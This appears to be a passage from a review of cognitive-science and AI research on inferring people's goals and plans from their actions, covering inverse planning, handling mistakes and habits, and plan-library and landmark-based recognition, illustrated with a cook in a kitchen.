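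Goals A and B were in the top and bottom corners on the far side of the wall. When the wall was solid, an alien going to either goal had to take the same route round it, and viewers rated the two goals similarly until the alien had passed the wall. When the wall had a gap but the alien still followed exactly the same path round it, viewers thought B was less likely early on, because an alien that wanted B would have taken the short cut through the gap.

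The researchers compared four models. One assumed the alien had a single fixed goal, so it could explain detours only as noise. Another allowed the goal to change along the way, and a third allowed a subgoal, such as stopping at a particular square. The fourth used only the alien's latest step.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path and then judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point. The third experiment tested whether people infer subgoals. Its 23 participants watched an alien travel to a goal from up to four starting points, in some cases passing through the same square on every trip, and then rated which of two routes it would take from somewhere new. People expected the alien to take the indirect route if it had repeatedly gone out of its way to visit that square, and more so if the detour was long. Similarly, a cook who goes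 past the kitchen window on every trip to the sink, rather than just once, probably wants something there.

These are the correlations between each model's predictions and people's average ratings:

| Model | Judging while watching | Looking back | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal allowed | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
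| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments, but in the first its correlation with viewers' ratings was only 0.97, against 0.96 for the latest-step model. The two models made similar predictions for most of the animations, because an alien that walks straight to its goal is also heading for it at every step. They differed in a few trials where the alien had walked around a wall instead of through a gap in it, and its latest moves suited A and B equally well. Viewers remembered the ignored short cut and rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the latest-step model gave them about equal probability. These few trials are better evidence that people use the whole path than the overall correlations are.

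Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum built the latest-step model as a special case of the changing-goal model, in which the alien may pick a new goal after every step. Both models therefore use a planner to calculate the probability of the latest step. Comparing them tests whether people remember earlier steps, but not whether people's expectations come from planning.

No single model best predicted people's judgements in all three experiments. The researchers suggest that, in each experiment, participants settled on whichever kind of goal best explained everything the aliens did. To check this, they calculated how probable the aliens' movements were under each model, without using participants' ratings. In each experiment, the model that made the movements most probable also best predicted people's judgements. This supports their suggestion, but they made it after seeing the results and had only three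 experiments to check it against.

The best-fitting β also varied, from 0.5 for the changing-goal model in the second experiment to 5 for the subgoal model in the third. This may be partly because the experimenters told participants in the second experiment that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. People seem to adjust how much efficiency they expect, which makes sense, but letting β vary also gives a model more room to fit their answers.

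### Easy goals, impossible goals and pauses

The maze models used the aliens' movements but not how long they stopped to think, or whether a goal was hard or impossible to reach. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) tested these factors with Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes around a grid. The 95 participants first tried to solve 23 puzzles, 9 of them impossible. They then saw maps with two possible destinations for a box and judged which destination another player was aiming for. They saw the player's moves on some trials and only the map on others.

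When people saw only the map, 61 percent of their answers favoured the solvable goal when the other was impossible. But people may have been avoiding hard goals in general, and an impossible goal is an extreme case of a hard one. On maps with one easy goal, they preferred that goal whether or not the other could be solved. Zhang and colleagues wrote a simple formula for this preference. Each goal gets a difficulty score, which is 5 plus the length of its shortest solution, with the length capped at 26. The prior for goal A is B's score divided by the sum of both scores. If tea took 5 steps and soup took 15, their scores would be 10 and 20, and tea would get a prior of two thirds. Across the 20 maps, the formula's priors correlated with people's judgements at 0.91.

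The player's moves affected observers' judgments much more than solvability did. On maps designed to test this, observers' average confidence that the player was pursuing the solvable goal started at 0.56. It rose to 0.81 if the player moved towards that goal and fell to 0.24 if the player moved towards the impossible one. Observers evidently accept that people sometimes attempt things they can't do, as when a cook tries to whip cream that has already turned to butter.

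Pauses mattered less. On maps with an easy goal and a hard one, confidence in the easy goal rose from 0.69 to 0.86 when the player moved quickly, but only to 0.75 after a long pause. On other maps, one goal could be reached by two good routes, so a pause might mean that the player was choosing between them. There, confidence in the goal with one route was 0.58 after a short pause and 0.56 after a long one. The difference between the two kinds of map is reasonable, because a pause is weak evidence of someone's goal if people with either goal pause for about as long. When the participants solved the puzzles themselves, they thought for 2.8 seconds on average at the key step towards an easy goal and 7.8 seconds towards a hard one, but having two routes added less than a second.

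Zhang and colleagues then combined three priors with five ways of calculating the likelihood. The most accurate combination used the easiness prior and a planner that looks ahead while it plays instead of solving the whole puzzle first. It left out thinking times, because including them improved accuracy on the maps with an easy goal but not overall. The choice of likelihood affected accuracy much more than the choice of prior. Likelihoods from an ideal planner were the least accurate, which suggests that people don't expect others to have worked everything out in advance. However, the choice of moves put the ideal planner at a disadvantage. On two of the three kinds of map, the researchers had deliberately chosen moves that were equally efficient for both goals, so the ideal planner could only rate the goals equally.

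The results also suggest a different account, in which people look at actions first and turn to difficulty or timing only if the actions don't make the goal clear. Zhang and colleagues consider this possible and leave it for later research. This account would be hard to distinguish from Bayesian inference in their experiment, because a prior of 0.56 is so close to even that it would hardly affect a perfect Bayesian's conclusion after an informative move.

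### Adding a body and gravity

Unlike a dot in a maze, a person is limited by their body and by the physics of the objects they handle. A cook carrying a full pot with both hands can't open the fridge, and someone who pulls a pan from the bottom of a stack may bring the rest down. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called GenEA that accounts for these limits. It plans at three levels, choosing actions such as picking up a block, computing how the body would have to move to perform them, and simulating what gravity would then do to the objects. GenEA scores a plan by the kinetic energy of its movements and treats plans that need less energy as more probable, as in the formula above. Some of the plans that need the least energy use gravity, for example by removing a block so that the ones above it drop into place.

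In the main experiment, 60 participants looked at pictures of five coloured blocks. On some trials they saw hands picking up one or two blocks and chose between two finished structures that the person might be building. On others they saw the finished structure and chose between two possible first actions. They used a slider to show how strongly they preferred an option. Their average answers correlated with the model's at 0.88.

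Shah and colleagues compared GenEA with a version that had no physics, which amounts to task-and-motion planning, a standard method in robotics. They also compared it with simple rules that needed no planner, such as choosing the structure whose blocks had the shortest distance left to travel, and with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5, which can interpret images as well as text. GenEA fitted people's judgements significantly better than any of these. The comparison with the physics-free version is the most informative because the two models differ in little else. It suggests that people consider what will fall when they work out what somebody is building.

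GenEA also predicted how long people took to answer. They tended to answer faster when it gave one option much more probability than the other, with a correlation of −0.54. That accounts for about 29 percent of the variation between trials, which is a lot given that nobody had asked participants to hurry. GenEA predicted response times better than participants' own ratings did, which suggests that people slowing down when they can't decide is not the whole explanation.

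In a second experiment, 60 people judged whether someone had rearranged blocks with one hand or two, and the correlation was 0.93. The physics made no difference to the prediction of response times in this experiment. In a third, people judged how hard it would be to cross a row of platforms, and the correlation was 0.91. Because they were judging difficulty, this result supports the planner more than the account of goal inference.

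The main experiment may make people look slightly more orderly than they are. The researchers collected data from 83 people and excluded 23 who gave inconsistent answers when the same problem reappeared in different colours. They had registered this rule in advance, and it is a sensible way to remove inattentive people, but it may also have removed some who were attentive and found the problems confusing.

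### When the prior decides

GenEA, like most models of this kind, gives every candidate goal the same prior. That is reasonable when an experimenter has just presented two block structures and said nothing about either. In a kitchen, though, it would treat lobster and toast as equally likely breakfasts, even though toast is far more common.

The prior can change the answer. Suppose the cook with the pot and the carrot lives in a household that eats pasta most nights, making the priors 0.7 for pasta, 0.1 for soup and 0.2 for tea. The same two actions would leave pasta at about 0.65 and soup at 0.30. A guest who didn't know this about the household could reason as well as a housemate and still reach a different conclusion. The housemate would usually be right, because their prior is based on real knowledge. But an observer with a mistaken idea of someone can also keep believing it through several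 actions that are evidence against it.

Researchers can make almost any judgement about a goal fit Bayes' rule if they choose the prior afterwards. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues asked people about the likely goal on each map without showing any moves, which measured the prior separately from the judgements they wanted to explain. In a real kitchen, a researcher could ask the observer, before the cook comes in, what the cook is likely to make.

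The prior matters most when an action serves several goals equally well, as filling the pot does for pasta and soup. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* describes a chef who sends for two raw eggs, which are as useful for a frittata as for a soufflé. The request doesn't show which dish the chef is making, so an uncertain answer is appropriate. Watching longer helps only when the cook reaches a step that differs between the goals.

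The same limit applies to Anscombe's chain of descriptions. Filling the pot is an efficient way to boil water, to make soup and to feed the guests, so the observer can't decide from the likelihoods alone which of these to call the goal. The likelihoods are more useful for recognizing side effects. A cook who wanted to raise the water bill could leave the tap running and wouldn't bother with a pot. Inverse planning therefore gives a reason to dismiss raising the bill as a goal, even though filling the pot does raise it.

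*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) notes that such methods also typically consider only a finite set of goals. In the experiments above, the researchers usually supplied this set.

### What a close fit shows

Correlations of 0.9 and above are unusual in psychology, but these compare a model with average answers, so they don't show that individuals carry out the calculations in their heads. An average can look more Bayesian than anyone who contributed to it. Suppose a hundred people watched the pot and the carrot, and 64 were certain of soup, 33 of pasta and 3 of tea. Their average would match the calculation almost exactly, though none of them had weighed one goal against another. The participants in these studies could give graded answers, so they probably weren't all guessing like this. But readers in the older experiments that Blaylock describes offered one hypothesis at a time, and a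 correlation with the average can't show how many participants in these studies did the same.

A correlation also ignores how extreme the predictions are. A model whose probabilities were always twice as far from 0.5 as people's would correlate with them perfectly. In the mazes, very different assumptions gave similar results. Baker and colleagues tried values of β from 0.25 to 4 in their 2007 experiment on judgements made while watching. An alien choosing between two routes would take one that was two squares shorter only 62 percent of the time at the lower value, and almost always at the higher value. Yet every version of the changing-goal model had a correlation between 0.91 and 0.98. Those judgements are good evidence that people expect movement towards a goal, but poor evidence of how efficient they expect it to be.

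More tests of the same kind won't help much if the rival models agree about most of them. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing environments by how much they are likely to reveal about hidden features of someone's thinking. In the experiment with the gap in the wall, for example, a few well-chosen trials separated models that the other trials barely distinguished. Choosing kitchens this way could show whether people imagine the cook's work or rely on shortcuts such as counting cutting boards.

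Shah and colleagues follow the vision scientist David Marr in distinguishing the problem a mind solves from the procedure it uses to solve it. GenEA is an account of the problem. They don't claim to know the procedure, and say the mind might approximate the same answers with a collection of smaller models. The response times are a clue, since a procedure that people use should take longer on harder problems. But many procedures would slow down when two options are nearly equal, including some that never calculate a probability.

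It is also unclear where an observer's expectations about efficiency come from. People might have a general theory that others act efficiently, or they might imagine how they would plan in the cook's place. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum point out that their equations fit both accounts, and suggest testing whether how observers plan for themselves predicts how they interpret others. Zhang and colleagues came close to doing this, because their participants solved the puzzles before judging another player's goal. Likelihoods based on those solutions fitted the judgements well, though no better than the best planning program. But the researchers pooled everyone's solutions, so the result doesn't show whether a person who always fills the kettle first, even for soup, expects other cooks to do the same.

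## Goals behind mistakes, failed attempts and changes of mind

A cook making a cake has put flour, butter and eggs in a bowl. The recipe now needs sugar, but the cook picks up the wrong jar and adds salt. Most people watching would notice the salt and still believe the cook wants a cake, but basic inverse planning handles this case badly.

Suppose the cook is making a cake, and the flour, butter and eggs have led the observer to favour cake over bread by nine to one. The cook then adds salt. Under the bread hypothesis, this saves two steps, so with a β of 1 it has a probability of 0.88. Under the cake hypothesis, it adds ten steps because the cook must start again with a clean bowl, so its probability is about 0.000045. The odds become about 2,000 to one in favour of bread, and the observer wrongly rejects cake.

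The observer can avoid this by expecting less efficiency. With a β of 0.1, the same starting odds leave cake ahead by more than four to one. But an action that saves two steps has a probability of only 55 percent, so taking the butter and eggs would hardly have been evidence for cake. With a low β, the observer also treats the mistake as random noise, which makes all mistakes that set the cook back equally just as likely as each other. The cook would be as likely to ruin the batter with vinegar as with salt, although only salt looks like sugar.

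### People who plan only part of the way

Many mistakes come from starting before working everything out. A cook might grease the tin with the last of the butter and then have none for the batter. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model people who make such mistakes in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*. In their model, a person plans a limited way ahead, carries out that partial plan, and plans again when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

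Each bout of planning has a budget, which is the number of possible situations the person considers before stopping. The model draws the budget at random, with an average of 38 in the main tests. The person tends to consider promising situations first:

P(s) ∝ exp(−[c(s) + h(s, g)] / γ)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to situation s, h(s, g) is a rough estimate of the remaining cost of reaching goal g, and γ (gamma) sets how random the search is. The formula looks like the one for choosing actions in inverse planning, but it describes what the person thinks about. Once the person has a partial plan, they follow it, but the plan can be bad because h may leave out something important. In a maze, for example, h might measure the distance to a gem and ignore the locked doors in between.

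Calculating the posterior exactly would mean including every partial plan the person could have made, and there are far too many. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore wrote Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a particle filter that keeps a small weighted sample of hypotheses and updates it with each observation. Each hypothesis consists of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the person acts, hypotheses that predicted the action gain weight. The algorithm extends a hypothetical plan only when the person has reached the end of it or departed from it, so it never has to solve the whole problem for every goal in advance.

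If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, SIPS discards weak ones and copies strong ones. It can then propose a goal that now looks close, even one it discarded earlier, or go back to roughly where a hypothetical plan went wrong and replan from there. An observer who had ruled out cake as the cook's goal could reconsider it in this way when the cook empties the bowl and reaches for the sugar.

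### Accuracy and speed

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested SIPS on four problems. In Taxi, a driver takes a passenger across a small grid. In Doors, Keys & Gems, someone crosses a maze to collect one of three gems, and each key opens only one door. In Block Words, someone stacks lettered blocks to spell one of five words. In Intrusion Detection, an attacker pursues one of 20 goals on a set of computer servers.

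The main comparison was with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the basic inverse-planning formula and calculates the value of each action for every possible goal beforehand. Most of the problems have too many situations to go through in full, so one version sampled situations at random. Another version sampled them from the sequences in the test, which a real observer couldn't do. A second method, plan recognition as planning, compares the shortest plan that fits the actions so far with the shortest plan the person could have followed from the start.

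The table covers inefficient sequences. It gives how often each method ranked the true goal first when three quarters of the sequence was over, and the average computing time per step:

| Problem | SIPS | Inverse reinforcement learning, random sample | Inverse reinforcement learning, test sequences known | Plan recognition as planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 67%, 2.3 s | 92%, 0.2 s | 79%, 0.2 s | 100%, 7.7 s |
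| Doors, Keys & Gems | 70%, 0.9 s | 33%, 133 s | 75%, 6.3 s | 83%, 3.1 s |
| Block Words | 97%, 4.4 s | 53%, 61 s | 93%, 2.1 s | 100%, 39 s |
| Intrusion Detection | 80%, 27 s | 5%, 1,040 s | 100%, 5.6 s | 100%, 330 s |

SIPS was much more accurate than the random-sample version of inverse reinforcement learning on every problem except Taxi, which has only 125 possible situations. Plan recognition as planning was more accurate than SIPS on all four problems but took roughly three to twelve times as long. The times for inverse reinforcement learning come from a different computer, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

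The test also favoured SIPS, because the researchers generated the inefficient sequences with the same planning model and settings that SIPS assumed. On sequences produced by five people, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79 percent of the time in the maze and 73 percent in Block Words.

Most of these problems don't allow irreversible failures, so the table hardly tests the ability that SIPS was meant to add. The evidence for that ability comes from a few worked examples. In one, a person who wants the blue gem needs two more keys but walks past them and uses their only key on the first door. SIPS identifies the blue gem as the goal when the person turns towards that door, and its answer stays the same when the gem becomes unreachable. Inverse reinforcement learning favours the red gem throughout. Plan recognition as planning assumes that people can always still reach their goals, so it ends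 up rating all three gems equally likely. In another example, it wrongly picks the only gem the person can still get.

When someone turns back for a forgotten key, inverse reinforcement learning infers too little from the return, because the method allows for people randomly undoing their last few steps. SIPS treats it as part of a new plan. In a pilot study of ten sequences, SIPS's inferences had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for inverse reinforcement learning. The study had only eight participants (five, according to the supplement).

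### How people read mistakes

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues ran larger experiments and added two kinds of mistake to the model in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021). In a mistaken action, the person has a good plan but accidentally does something else, such as dropping a block. In a mistaken goal, the person temporarily confuses what they want with something similar, such as a misspelling of the word they mean to spell.

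In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 animations of someone collecting gems and chose the most likely goal at several points. In one animation, the person wanted the red gem but used a key too early and locked themselves out. Viewers recognised the goal as soon as the first door opened, though they could see the person would never reach the gem. The standard model of noisy action shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, because the person could get that one without a key.

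The full model correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 overall and fitted best when plans were mistaken. When the person took a few false steps and corrected them, models that included only random action did slightly better. This makes sense because random action describes a false step well, but not a mistaken plan such as walking to the bus stop before going back for the house keys.

In the second experiment, 27 people watched someone spell words with blocks. In one case, the person meant to spell "pear" but stacked "paer". Viewers identified the word at once and stuck to it, while the noisy-action model gave a higher probability to "reap", which would have taken fewer steps to reach from "paer". The full model's overall correlation was 0.86. It did best on misspellings, but other models did slightly better on mistaken plans and actions. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that the planning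 mistakes here were too brief to distinguish from noise, because the person had to undo only one or two actions.

The researchers also asked people whether they had noticed a mistake in the last two animations. People noticed 81 percent of the mistakes in the maze and 70 percent in the block task, but they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20 percent of the time. So an observer may infer the right goal without being able to say what went wrong. A friend could hand the cook the sugar without knowing whether the cook misread the label or wasn't looking.

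### Habits

Someone may have moved the salt last week to where the sugar used to be. If so, the cook may have reached for the salt out of habit, and an observer who knows about the move has even less reason to doubt that the cook is making a cake. In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016) tested whether people allow for habits in this way.

In Gershman and colleagues' first experiment, 264 people watched someone take the shortest route home from work either twice or eight times. A new shortcut then opened. Ninety-four percent of those who had seen two trips expected the person to use it, compared with 86 percent of those who had seen eight. Participants therefore allowed for habit, but perhaps too little. Gershman and colleagues mention research on virtual mazes in which most people who had repeated a route nine times missed half of the shortcuts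 that appeared afterwards.

In two follow-up experiments, participants read how many days the person had been commuting. When the instructions mentioned habit, participants thought the old route was more likely after more days of commuting, up to a probability of about a half. The number of days made no reliable difference when the instructions left out the word.

People more readily used habit to predict what someone would do in a story about a doorknob. A man starts a new job and knows his office door will jam if he turns the knob counter-clockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely counter-clockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 83 if his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 if they turned counter-clockwise. In another experiment, the prediction for a man used to turning knobs counter-clockwise was 33 if he was rushing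 and 64 if he hesitated first.

A separate group read that he had turned the knob the wrong way and trapped a co-worker for the day. If his doorknobs at home turned that way, 32 of the 41 participants put it down to habit and only one said he wanted to trap the co-worker. If they didn't, 27 called it an accident and five said he meant to do it. In either case, few people thought he was trying to trap the co-worker, even though his action was a perfectly efficient way to do so.

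### When behaviour looks irrational

An observer can't always tell what kind of mistake someone is making. In *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, Masters and Sardina (2019) propose estimating how inefficiently a person is behaving and being less confident about the person's goal when the behavior is less efficient. After watching a cook ruin two bowls of batter, an observer using this approach would draw weaker conclusions from the next jar the cook picked up.

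Inefficient behaviour can still be easy to interpret. *Towards computational modeling of human goal recognition* discusses experiments in which people often recognised the goals of very inefficient movements quickly and correctly, and took longer over efficient ones. This may be because the efficient routes to two places can overlap for most of the way, while a wide swing to the left may point clearly to one of them. Inefficiency should lower an observer's confidence only if it makes the possible goals harder to tell apart.

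### Changes of mind

Someone's goal may also change partway through, as when a cook stops wanting a cake. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) lists a changed goal as one reason a player in a puzzle game might abandon a sensible series of moves. Participants in Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's maze experiments seemed to allow for such changes when inferring goals.

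When an observer allows for changes of mind, older evidence counts for less. Suppose the observer gives cake a probability of 0.90 and bread 0.10, and thinks the cook has a 0.10 chance of switching dishes before each action. The probability of cake falls to 0.82 before the next action, and to about 0.70 after three actions that would suit either dish. An observer who thinks people rarely change their minds makes better use of early evidence but takes longer to notice a real switch.

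This differs from the temporary confusion in the "paer" example, where the observer still wants to know the original goal, so the early evidence keeps its value. What the cook does next usually helps to distinguish a mistake from a change of mind. If the cook swears, empties the bowl and starts again with sugar, the salt was a mistake. If the cook looks at the salt, shrugs and fetches the yeast, the goal is now probably bread.

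### Good at one goal or bad at another

Once an observer allows for mistakes, the same behaviour can fit very different goals. A cook who ruins a cake with salt may have wanted a nice cake and made a mistake, or may have wanted a horrible one. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer can't tell which goal is right from behaviour alone, even by preferring simple explanations.

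Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person with two unknowns. The reward function R represents what the person wants by scoring actions in each situation. The planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and includes all of the person's skill, biases and errors. A planner and reward function together fit the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π (pi) is what the person would do in every possible situation. Any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a planner that produces π whatever its input. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the observer is already assumed to know π completely.

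Choosing the simplest explanation that fits does not reliably rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour. The cook might want nothing and simply behave this way, might want every act for its own sake, including spilling the flour, or might hate every act and always choose the worst option available. Each of these explanations is barely more complicated than the behaviour, because a program that already describes the behaviour needs only a few more lines to express it.

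Reversing both the goal and the competence in a sensible explanation also adds almost no complexity. A fairly competent cook who wants a nice cake behaves exactly like a cook who wants a horrible cake and gets nearly everything backwards, and programs describing the two would differ by little more than two minus signs.

These results hold only for what Armstrong and Mindermann call reasonable programming languages, since a contrived language could make any explanation short. They also conjecture, on informal grounds, that the sensible explanation is considerably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. Even if the conjecture is wrong, we still can't use simplicity to tell the competent cook from the backwards one.

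People do make such judgements and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as roughly rational. In the kitchen, observers know that people generally like cakes to taste nice and that salt looks like sugar. Suppose one cook in 10,000 would salt a cake deliberately, while a cook who wants a nice cake picks up the salt by mistake once in 200 times. Both explanations fit the action, but a mistake is about 50 times as likely as sabotage.

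Armstrong and Mindermann say that people can't have learned these shared assumptions from observation. When a cook adds salt and says "oops", an observer can conclude that the cook confused salt with sugar only by already assuming something about how people's words relate to what they want. Saying "oops" is also behaviour, and a cook who got everything backwards would say it after a success. Observers can also draw on their own experience of wanting sugar and picking up salt, but they still have to assume that other people are like them.

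The models earlier in this section rely on similar assumptions. SIPS allows for imperfect planning, but the researchers limited the possible goals to three gems, so it can't infer that someone wants to be locked out. That restriction is sensible, and the participants probably shared it. Such assumptions can also fail when the observer and the cook come from different places. A guest who doesn't know that Tibetan butter tea is supposed to be salty may think that somebody putting salt in a pot of tea is making a mistake.

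## Recognising a plan when some of its steps are unseen

An observer comes back from a phone call to find carrot peelings on the board and the cook stirring a pot. To guess what the cook is making, the observer must consider what probably happened during the call. Basic inverse planning scores each action given the state of the kitchen just before it, so it works best when the observer has seen every step. Computer scientists handle unseen steps by fitting the observed actions into a whole plan, which can come from a library of recipes or from a planning program. A quicker method checks only for the steps that every plan for a goal must include.

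### Recipes in a library

A *plan library* is a stored list of activities and their parts. The entry for making soup might list preparing vegetables, boiling water and simmering the vegetables in it. Another entry might divide preparing vegetables into peeling and chopping. Activities that aren't part of anything larger in the library, such as making soup, are called *top-level* activities.

In Kautz and Allen's 1986 theory, the best explanation is the one with the fewest top-level activities. Suppose the observer sees the cook boil a pot of water and peel some carrots. Pasta would explain the water and a salad would explain the carrots, but soup explains both, so it is the best explanation. The observer can then use the library to infer the unseen steps. The cook must have filled the pot, and will soon put the carrots in it. If stock has the same steps, the observer can conclude only that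 the cook is making soup or stock, but can still predict the simmering because both recipes include it.

This reasoning works only if the library is complete, because the observer treats the listed explanations as the only ones. Without some such restriction, the number of possible explanations grows quickly. Kautz criticises programs that turn "soup involves carrots" into "carrots may mean soup", because such rules "generate staggering numbers of possible plans".

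Counting activities also ignores how common they are. Suppose a cook boils a kettle and beats an egg at breakfast time. A pork pie explains both actions, since its pastry uses boiling water and its glaze uses egg, so the theory ranks one pie above tea and an omelette. But if the cook makes a pie on one morning in 1,000, and makes both tea and an omelette on one morning in 50, the second explanation starts out 20 times as likely.

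One way to rank explanations is to give each assumption a numerical penalty and look for the set with the lowest combined penalty. Kautz discusses such a system but notes that nobody had a theoretical basis for combining the penalties, which probability theory provides. In *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition*, Charniak and Goldman (1991) use rules to build a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which events affect the probability of which others. For example, making soup or making a salad would raise the probability of peeling carrots. The program then calculates which plans are most probable given the observed actions.

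Adding probabilities doesn't help with a dish that isn't in the library. If a cook stirs peanut butter into carrot soup for the first time, a program whose library has only ordinary carrot soup and satay sauce may infer that the cook is making both, or find no explanation. The program can also fail to recognise a familiar dish if the cook makes it in a new way, such as by heating the water in a microwave because the stove is broken.

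### A planner in place of the library

A planning program can find the microwave method even if no one has stored it, as long as the observer describes what each action requires and what it changes. Chopping, for example, requires a knife and a whole carrot, and leaves a chopped carrot. *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2016) shows how to translate plan libraries into such descriptions, including libraries in which the order of steps is only partly fixed. The planner can therefore use the plans in the library and also combine their actions in other ways.

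*Plan Recognition as Planning* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2009) presents a method that keeps a candidate goal only if at least one optimal plan for it includes the observed actions in order. The planner fills in the unseen steps, but one wasted step can eliminate the true goal. *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (Ramírez and Geffner, 2010) illustrates this with someone who crosses a grid to one of six goals by a slightly roundabout route. The route doesn't fit a shortest path to any of the goals, so the 2009 method rejects all six.

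The 2010 method runs the planner twice for each goal. The first run finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions in order, and the second finds the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between their costs, Δ (delta), is the first cost minus the second, and it gives the likelihood:

P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ))

Here O is the sequence of observed actions, G is the goal, and β has the same role as before. Suppose the observer sees the cook open a carton of stock and later stir a pot. The shortest soup plan that includes both actions takes 8 steps, and the shortest that doesn't takes 10. Δ is therefore −2, and with a β of 1 the likelihood is about 0.88. If the goal were pasta, the shortest plan might take 11 steps with the stock and 9 without it, so Δ would be 2 and the likelihood about 0.12. The two observations multiply the odds of soup against pasta by about seven.

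The second run lets the method detect when a goal makes an action hard to avoid. Suppose a cook takes out a large pot. Someone making rice could use the pot or a rice cooker with equal effort, but someone making soup would need two extra steps to manage without the pot. Taking the pot doesn't lengthen the shortest plan for either dish, so the 2009 method treats them alike. The 2010 method assigns taking the pot a likelihood of 0.5 if the goal is rice and 0.88 if it is soup.

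After six moves in the grid example, reaching goal A by a route that includes those moves costs about 3.2 more than reaching it without them. For goal C, the difference is about 0.8. With a β of 1 and equal priors, C is between seven and eight times as likely as A, although the moves are wasteful for both. The method comes to favour the true goal, E, as the walker gets closer to it.

Ramírez and Geffner do this with an unaltered planner by adding a marker to the planning problem. The marker switches on only when the observed actions have all occurred in the right order. The planner then has to reach the goal with the marker on in one run and off in the other.

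The formula considers only the best plan in each run, however many others are equally good. Suppose there are four equally short ways to make soup, and only one starts with an onion. If a cook is equally likely to choose any of them, the probability of seeing the onion first is one in four. But the best plan with the onion is as short as the best plan without it, so the formula gives one in two. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this error. It could matter a good deal in kitchens, where many recipes allow the same steps in several orders.

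They tested the method on six sets of problems, one of them in a kitchen. The program had to decide whether someone was preparing breakfast, lunch or dinner. It was told only when the person took objects or used appliances, and had to infer activities such as making cereal. Given 10 percent of the actions, it ranked the true meal first, sometimes in a tie, in 88 percent of problems. Given half the actions, it did so in all of them. Ties were common, and even with all the visible actions, an average of about 1.5 of the three meals ranked first. The test also treated the three meals as equally likely at the start, whereas an observer in a real kitchen could take the time of day into account.

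Finding the lowest-cost plans took between 78 and 488 seconds per kitchen problem on average. A faster planner that accepted the first plan it found took less than two seconds and did almost as well. But on a version of Block Words with 20 possible words, given 10 percent of the actions, the faster planner never ranked the true word first, while the slower one always did. The likelihood depends on a small difference between two plan costs, so a rough estimate of either can reverse the ranking.

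### Steps that every plan must include

A *landmark* is a fact or action that every plan for a given goal must include. If the cook is making pasta, for example, the pasta has to go into hot water at some point. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that scores each candidate goal by the share of its landmarks the observer has seen. Finding every landmark exactly can be as hard as planning, but a program can find an approximate set fairly quickly. It only has to do this once, and can then score the goals by counting the landmarks seen.

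Suppose pasta has four landmarks in this kitchen: filling the pot, boiling the water, adding the pasta and draining it. Carrot soup has five: filling the pot, boiling the water, cutting the carrots, adding them and adding a stock cube. The observer sees the cook fill the pot and boil the water. Pasta scores two out of four, or 0.5, and soup scores two out of five, or 0.4, so the method picks pasta.

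But the cook has done nothing that favours pasta. Both dishes require both observed steps, and pasta scores higher only because its list of landmarks is shorter. A boiled egg, with three landmarks, would score 0.67, higher than either. The two-run planning method avoids this mistake. If no plan for a dish can leave out the observed steps, their likelihood is 1 for that dish, so pasta and soup would keep their prior odds. Counting only the landmarks that the other candidates lack would also remove pasta's lead, because pasta and soup would both score zero.

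The landmark method correctly identifies soup once the observer sees the cook do something distinctive. Cutting the carrots raises soup's score to three out of five, ahead of pasta. But the score counts only landmarks the observer saw, so an observer who was on the phone while the cook cut the carrots would still choose pasta.

Gusmão and colleagues, who compared language models against the method, report that its accuracy rose with the share of actions observed. Across four sets of problems with about 14 candidate goals on average, the true goal was among the method's top-ranked answers 45 percent of the time when it was given 10 percent of the actions, 69 percent with half of them, and 99 percent with all of them. The method took about three seconds per problem.

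### Soup and tea at the same time

A cook who peels carrots, fills the kettle, chops the carrots and then reaches for a tea bag may be making soup and tea together. An observer who assumes the cook has only one goal might think the cook has given up on soup, but then it would be odd for the cook to return to the carrots after filling the kettle.

Kautz and Allen's theory adds a second top-level activity when one can't explain all the observed actions. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman et al., 1999) instead starts from how people carry out plans, which lets it combine evidence from a series of actions that belong to interleaved plans. The model also covers cases where somebody else intervenes, as when a friend switches on the kettle and the cook no longer needs to.

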